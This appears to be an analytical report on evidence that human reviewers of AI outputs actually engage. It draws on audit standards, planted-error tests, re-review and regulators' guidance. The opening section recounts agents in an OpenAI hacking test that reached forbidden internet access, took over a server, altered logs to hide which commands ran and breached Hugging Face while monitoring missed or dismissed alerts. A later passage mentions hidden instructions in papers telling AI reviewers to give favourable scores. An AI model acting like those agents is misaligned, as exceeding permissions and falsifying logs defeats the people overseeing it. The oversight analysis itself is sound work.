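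The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. People therefore oversaw the review of the agents in the attack largely by reading other agents' summaries. The investigators report that the agents they used made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a time, and say they could not rule out deliberate deception.

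In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered what the log showed, so that a command appeared to have run when a different one had. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not exclude subtler cases. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two were describing different logs.

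OpenAI's report also contains the fullest account of when people became aware of the agents' behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Not stated | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Alert from a security monitoring tool | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
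| 5 July | Alert after an internal server failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline |
| 19 July | Alert from the security monitoring tool | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The investigation of that alert | Staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company |

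The attack falls between the third and fourth rows. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and its report doesn't mention anyone examining the agents' activity between then and the alert on 19 July. The report doesn't rule out that someone did, and it doesn't give the date when a person first read a transcript from the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

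OpenAI also had automated monitoring, but mostly for other purposes. The security tool looked for unusual activity on the company's systems. Other monitors examined models' written reasoning, but OpenAI had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research such as these tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert is the most instructive because people did respond to it. They investigated, connected the activity to the test and the message board, and let the run continue. A record of their work might have been good evidence of engagement, even though the decision was bad. OpenAI does not explain the decision. Staff may have dismissed the warning because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

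The responders' findings also did not promptly reach the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. OpenAI writes that in early July the existence of the message board was not apparent to those leaders, although responders had identified one on 27 June. Proof that an employee examined an output therefore does not prove that the people with authority to stop the system knew what she had found.

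These dates come from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so METR did not check who had looked at what, or when.

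OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also assumes that the person who received the alert would have acted on it, which did not happen in June.

To address that weakness, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Under the new arrangement, someone has to choose to let a run continue, which can leave a record with a name and a time, whereas the June run continued by default. This is another approval request, with the same weakness if staff receive too many. OpenAI does not report how many alerts its staff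 receive in a day.

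## Records that can show engagement

Under OpenAI's new rule, a decision to let a test continue can leave a record of a name and a time. Company auditors have worked with records like that for decades. Managers at large companies regularly review the accounts and sign to show they have done so. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of larger US companies have had to judge whether these reviews work, and therefore how much a signature proves.

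### What auditors want besides a signature

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those auditors. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. The alert is guidance and creates no rules. The staff issued it because inspectors had found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%), the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Inspectors often reported poor testing of managers' reviews as one of the problems.

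The alert gives an example of a better test. A company has four branches, and each month the head of accounts at each branch compares its expenses with last year's figures and with the forecast. She investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, and the two then discuss the results. The auditor checks whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that matter. For a few months, he repeats the comparison with the same figures and checks his list of significant differences against hers. He also reads summaries of some of the meetings between her and the chief financial officer to see what they concluded and corrected.

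This test works only if the company's records show what the reviewer examined, how large a difference she had to query, which queries she raised and how she resolved them. The benefits office could keep similar records. It might tell the caseworker to compare each applicant's declared income with their bank deposits and query any gap above £200 a month.

The £200 threshold makes a lack of queries informative, since without it a file with no queries could come from a careful caseworker or a careless one. An investigator can take 30 of the caseworker's approvals and look for gaps above £200. If he finds nine and she queried eight, she almost certainly read most of the statements. If she queried none, she either did not read them or ignored the rule. An unqueried gap of £600 in the applicant's own file would show that the check failed in that case. But many files have no gap above the threshold,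 and those would look the same whether or not she had read them.

The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching it performed, inspecting documents and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. The standard does not apply to lawsuits over denied care, but by its ranking, the sworn statements from naviHealth's managers about how reviews are supposed to work are the weakest kind of evidence. Under the standard, concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

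The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires auditors' working papers to show that they did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the papers what the auditors did, found and concluded. The papers must include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence, but can't prove on its own that the auditors did the work. Auditors must keep the papers for seven years, compared with the EU AI Act's minimum of six months for logs.

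Audit standards have limits as a model for AI review. *AS 2201* accepts that an effective control will sometimes fail, but a rejected applicant wants to know what happened in their own case. The alert also warns that comparisons with a forecast suit routine, predictable accounts but may not be precise enough for complex ones. A hiring manager judging whether an answer shows initiative has no equivalent of the £200 gap.

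Other kinds of record could help with such judgements, but there is little evidence for them. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. It found that researchers had argued for most safeguards without measuring them, and often cited human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule.

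### Deciding before the AI's output appears

The caseworker could decide each case before she sees the recommendation. She reads the file and enters "grant" or "refuse". The software then locks her entry and shows her the recommendation. She can keep her decision or change it, and the log contains both her first and final decisions.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, recommends this method for tasks that are not time-sensitive, as a way to detect automation bias.

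Suppose a reviewer's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation in 40 of 200 cases, and she switches to the recommendation in 36 of those 40. A later check finds that the AI was right in 30 of the 40 cases and wrong in 10. If she switched in all 30 cases where the AI was right and in 6 where it was wrong, she abandoned a correct decision six times to follow the AI. An ordinary log would show only four overrides in 200 cases.

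She could also type a guess and wait for the recommendation. If the AI recommends refusal in 30% of cases, a caseworker who enters "refuse" in a random 30% would match it about 116 times in 200 (58%). This caseworker matched it 160 times, far too often to have been guessing each time. But a match in one case is weak evidence that she read that file, because she is only about 1.4 times as likely to match the AI as someone who guesses.

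The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. The study does not show that delaying the suggestions would fix the problem, because a radiologist could still abandon a sound judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. The EDPS says that delaying the output can reduce automation bias, but does not say by how much.

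The main drawback is that the caseworker does all the work herself, so the AI saves her little time. The office could hide the recommendation in a random tenth of cases instead, but she would know which cases those were and might read them more carefully. The method also fails if she can see the recommendation elsewhere or asks a chatbot about the case first. It is even less practical for the hiring dashboard, because employers bought that tool to avoid reading every application.

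### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

The UK Home Office has used a tool that recommends action in immigration cases. Officials reportedly have to write a reason when they reject its advice but not when they accept it.

A rule that requires written reasons only when an official rejects the tool's recommendation makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing. If a reason takes three minutes to write, an official who rejects five recommendations a day spends 15 more minutes writing reasons than a colleague who accepts them all. An official who is unsure about a case and short of time therefore has an incentive to accept. The rule also produces no explanation for decisions that followed the tool, so a person who suspects rubber-stamping has no written reasons to examine.

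The argument for the rule is that rejections show an organisation where its tool goes wrong, whereas reasons for agreeing would mostly repeat one another. That is a good reason to record rejections, but those records don't help to prove that anyone reviewed the acceptances. Recording only rejections can also direct scrutiny at staff who disagree. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the software's profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. This is another possible explanation for the very low override rate there.

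An official with 60 cases a day would need three hours to write a reason for every case. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases she accepts would take less than 20 minutes a day. If those cases were chosen only after she had clicked to accept, she could not know in advance which ones to review more carefully. She could reopen the file to write the reason, but the log would show that she had done so.

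The question also matters, because a reviewer asked "Why do you agree?" may paraphrase the recommendation. The audit rule about contradictory information suggests asking her instead what in the file counts against the recommendation. A caseworker who refuses a claim might write that a letter describes rent arrears but predates the applicant's new job. If the recommendation didn't mention the letter, she must have found it elsewhere.

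### When an AI writes the reasons

Until recently, details like that were good evidence that the writer had opened the file. Now the caseworker can paste the file into a chatbot and ask for a reason that mentions two details and one opposing point. The chatbot would be a second automated check, which might be useful, but the record would make it look like a human check.

Academic peer review shows how common this may become. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Pangram Labs, whose software detects AI-written text, flagged about 15,900 of 75,800 peer reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated. The reviews were for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the estimate comes from an industry analysis that has not been peer reviewed.

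*Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a rival detector and compares it with Pangram's, EditLens, on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference.

| Classification | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors flagged most of the reviews as involving AI (56% and 66%), but their counts of fully AI-generated reviews differ by a factor of almost five. Nobody knows who wrote the reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right, only how large the errors might be. If Sem-Detect's 5% is correct, EditLens wrongly flagged at least 20% of the other reviews as fully AI-generated. If EditLens's 24% is correct, Sem-Detect missed at least 79% of the fully AI-generated ones. Sem-Detect's developers prefer a cautious tool because they consider a false accusation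 worse than a missed case.

Other tests leave the error rate of AI-text detectors uncertain. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports a detector that was tested on 320 ICLR reviews from 2021, half written by humans and half by AI. Its developers had trained it on the same reviews, so although it classified all of them correctly, the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. By the detector's classifications, the AI-written share of reviews rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

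*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) surveys studies of AI-text detection in peer review. One study found almost no AI-written reviews before 2022 and about 20% at ICLR in 2025. The low early figure suggests that the detector rarely flagged human writing, since it would otherwise have flagged more reviews from those years. However, the survey also lists a study that found high rates of false alarms, and a biomedical test in which detectors mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones.

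Even a good detector can be unfair to individuals. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written reasons and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. In an office where AI writes 20% of the reasons, about 4% of those flagged are human-written. If AI writes only 2% of the reasons, about 35% of those flagged are human-written. A manager could reasonably use the detector to estimate how common AI-written reasons are, but not to discipline a caseworker over one flagged paragraph.

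Knowing who wrote the text also doesn't establish who read the file. A reviewer who studies a paper for three hours may have an AI turn her notes into prose, and one who only skims the abstract may write every word himself. The length of a review doesn't help either. *MELD* (2026), another study of AI detection, found that flagged ICLR reviews had a median of 384 words in 2025, compared with 391 for the others.

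Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers who delegate. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes papers at another 2025 conference, ICML, that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable scores. An office could use the same method as a test by hiding a harmless instruction in a file, such as an instruction to mention an unusual word. If the word appeared in the caseworker's reason, that would be strong evidence that someone had given the file to an AI. Its absence would prove little, because the AI might ignore the instruction or the caseworker might remove it.

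Asking the caseworker about a decision soon afterwards is probably a better test. Once a week, a supervisor could pick three of her cases and ask why a particular document had not changed her mind. She couldn't prepare for every case, and a chatbot couldn't easily answer for her in person. The supervisor should note the questions and answers at the time, or the office would be relying on memory again.

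### Planted errors

Airport security uses a more direct test. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts realistic images of fake threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. The screener has to respond, and the software then shows her whether she caught the threat. The EDPS recommends the technique mainly to keep people alert, but the software also records how often each screener catches the inserted threats.

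Similarly, the benefits office could occasionally replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. If the caseworker approved it, the software would stop the decision before it affected the applicant. Because the office would know the recommendation was wrong, the result would be easier to interpret than an override rate.

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%. If she handles 100 files a week and one in 50 contains a planted error, testing her takes ten weeks with 20 errors and almost a year with 100.

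The catch rate is also evidence about individual files. If the planted errors are spread randomly and the caseworker can catch one only by checking the file, the share of files she checks must be at least her long-run catch rate. Even the bottom of the interval for that rate is 58%, so she more likely than not checked the file of an applicant chosen at random from that period. If she had checked only half the files and caught 80% of the errors in those, her chance of catching 16 or more would have been about 3 in 10,000.

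Catching planted errors is evidence that a reviewer engages with every kind of case only if errors are planted in every kind. A hiring manager who reads only the applications that the AI scored green could catch every error planted among them. To test whether she also reads those scored red, the employer would have to give a red score to an obviously strong application.

Planted errors have other weaknesses:

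- Reviewers may learn to recognise them, or warn one another when one appears.
- They test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant. A caseworker may become good at spotting false refusals of pensioners and still miss a new kind of error.
- They make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than in ordinary weeks and make the catch rate too optimistic.
- They deceive staff, who may resent it, and they can delay real cases.

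Anthropic's test of dangerous commands used the same method, but each tester saw only one such command. That was enough to estimate the group's rejection rate but showed very little about any individual tester.

### Reviewing a sample of approvals again

In a sampled re-review, a second person decides a sample of the caseworker's approved cases again. This resembles the repeat performance that auditors rank highest. The re-review is better evidence if the second reviewer can't see the first decision, because someone who knows that a colleague approved a case may simply agree. The EDPS distinguishes between checks in which the second person confirms or challenges a colleague's decision and checks in which two people judge without knowing each other's view.

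The earlier example, with an AI that errs in 5% of cases, shows how many files this takes. Of 100 approvals, about one would be wrong if the caseworker was careful and caught 80% of errors, and about five if she approved everything. If a reliable second reviewer found exactly five wrong approvals, that result would be about 53 times as likely if she had approved everything as if she had been careful. Rechecking all 100 files at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. A sample of ten is much less useful because, even if she had approved everything, 60% of such samples would contain no errors.

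However, re-review can't show whether the caseworker read the file. If she approved a correct recommendation without opening the file, the second reviewer will agree with her, because re-review only finds wrong outcomes. The office can partly solve this by comparing both their decisions and the queries each of them raised, as auditors do.

The EDPS also warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's output is less certain. An office could avoid some of the harm by holding every refusal for a day and re-reviewing the sample before sending any letters.

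### Sources opened and overrides made

Like gaze tracking, a log of opened documents is most useful for showing that a reviewer did not check something. If a refusal depends on a March bank statement and the log shows that nobody opened it, the caseworker did not check the refusal against the statement in that system, though she may have seen a printed copy.

The log can also support the caseworker when it shows that she searched for information unprompted. Suppose the recommendation mentions only the applicant's income, and she opens the tenancy agreement and then an old letter about rent. Someone who planned to approve whatever appeared on the screen would have little reason to do that. The log has to identify the exact documents and versions to show this. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to record which items they inspected.

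Overrides are much more informative when the office also re-reviews a sample of the caseworker's approvals, because it needs both records to estimate what share of the AI's errors she caught. Suppose she correctly overrides 40 recommendations in 1,000, and the sample suggests that about 10 of her approvals in total were wrong. She caught about 40 of 50 errors, or 80%.

### When a measure becomes a target

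According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. If the benefits office requires five minutes per file, a busy caseworker can open a file, answer her email and come back. Her average time will rise even though she reads no more than before. The other records can mislead in similar ways.

| Record | Easy way to look good | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
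| Time per case | Leave the file open | Many cases that end just after the minimum time |
| Decision before the output | Type a guess | Agreement with the output no better than chance |
| Written reasons | Reuse a sentence or ask an AI | Repeated wording, or questions about the case soon afterwards |
| Planted errors | Query almost everything | The number of correct outputs she queried |
| Documents opened | Click through every document | Very short views in the same order each time |
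| Overrides | Change correct outputs | Re-review of the changed cases |

Results from planted errors are harder to game than the other records, because the most reliable way to catch planted errors is to look for errors. But the office also has to count false alarms. A caseworker who catches 19 of 20 planted errors and queries 40% of correct recommendations may be a worse reviewer than one who catches 16 and queries 3%.

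Targets that reward something other than review can also undermine it. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 used automated comparisons of income data to demand money back from people on benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued. A review log would not have removed that pressure, and might only have added to the staff's paperwork.

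One defence is to make tests hard to predict, which is why *AS 2201* tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year. An office could change which cases it re-reviews and what kinds of error it plants. It could also leave the results out of bonus decisions, so that staff gain less from improving their numbers without improving their work. But measuring the catch rate would have little point if a very low one had no consequences.

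People can also falsify records after the event, including people who know what a good record looks like. Whitehouse (2016) reported that the PCAOB had warned auditors against improperly altering their papers in connection with its inspections. Under *AS 1215*, auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report. After that they may not delete anything, and they must date any addition, name the person who prepared it and give the reason for it. A similar rule would let the caseworker correct an incomplete note without making it look as if she had written the new text before her decision.

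### Delay, surveillance and liability

These records take time to produce, and if every decision needs a longer review, people who urgently need money wait longer for it, including those whose cases the AI got right. Re-reviewing a sample and planting occasional errors take much less time than requiring a full written reason for every decision, so they are a reasonable choice for routine decisions, although they mostly produce evidence about the reviewer rather than each case. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing someone from the country, evidence about each case is probably worth the delay.

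Detailed records also put reviewers under surveillance. A manager could use a log of every document, pause and click to see when the caseworker took a break or which colleague was slowest that morning. Such a log could also discourage the independence it is meant to prove. The EDPS argues that people can exercise real control over a system only if they don't fear consequences for overriding it, and a manager who sees every override can easily make staff afraid to override the system. Planted errors and re-review are less intrusive because they test a sample of decisions instead of monitoring the person all day. The office could keep the detailed log closed unless someone disputes a decision.

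Surveillance that covers only the reviewer can also distort blame, because it leaves out her managers, as in Tempe. The EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats and recommends examining the whole system after a failure, including alert thresholds and procedures. An organisation also needs records of the caseloads, deadlines and instructions that managers gave their staff to do this.

Good records can also create liability. Suppose an insurer tests its doctors with planted errors and finds that they catch only 40% of them. Patients' lawyers could request that result in a lawsuit, while a competitor that never ran the test would have no result to hand over. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the insurer not to test.

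The Uber ruling in Amsterdam creates the opposite incentive, because the company lost when it could not show what its reviewers had done. The incentive to keep records therefore depends on who suffers when evidence is missing. Audit regulators make the records compulsory, including the unfavourable parts, rather than relying on incentives alone. The EDPS describes a 2023 proposal by Laux that would also require organisations to share the results of tests of their human oversight. If every insurer had to publish its catch rate, one with a rate of 40% could no longer avoid embarrassment by not measuring it.

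### What two regulators recommend

The EDPS's advice overlaps substantially with the audit toolkit from the UK regulator, the ICO. The toolkit's *Human review* page separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

| Record or condition | EDPS | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before the output | Suggested for work that is not urgent | Not listed |
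| Reasons | Staff may have to explain rejections | Reasons for overrides, and the considerations behind final decisions |
| Planted errors | Simulated anomalies and fictional X-ray threats | "Mystery shopping" with misleading information, as an option |
| Re-review | Sampling and a second reviewer | A documented sampling method and a process for overturning decisions |
| Time | Enough time for the type of decision | A manageable caseload |

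Both regulators recognise that a reviewer needs time, training and authority, and both ask for much more than a signature. The EDPS covers how people behave better and suggests tests that could reveal automation bias. The ICO's page is more useful for setting up a filing system, because it specifies the documents, sample sizes and error tolerances to record.

The ICO asks for a log of overrides, "including the reasons why". On its own, this would repeat the imbalance in the Home Office tool. But the ICO also asks organisations to log the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. Taken literally, that requirement includes decisions to agree with the AI, so it is more useful to someone challenging an approval. The EDPS's example of explaining rejected outputs is narrower.

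The ICO expects organisations to log overrides but treats mystery shopping, which tests reviewers with planted errors, as optional. Yet the share of planted errors that reviewers catch is much better evidence of whether they notice mistakes than a log of overrides. The ICO should normally expect this test from organisations that make thousands of decisions a week, such as a large insurer or a benefits agency.

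If a small employer makes 200 decisions a year and plants an error in one of every 50, it gets only four results, too few to judge its reviewer by. It would do better to copy the auditors and record what she compared, which differences she had to query and what she did about them. A colleague could then repeat the check on 20 files in an afternoon.
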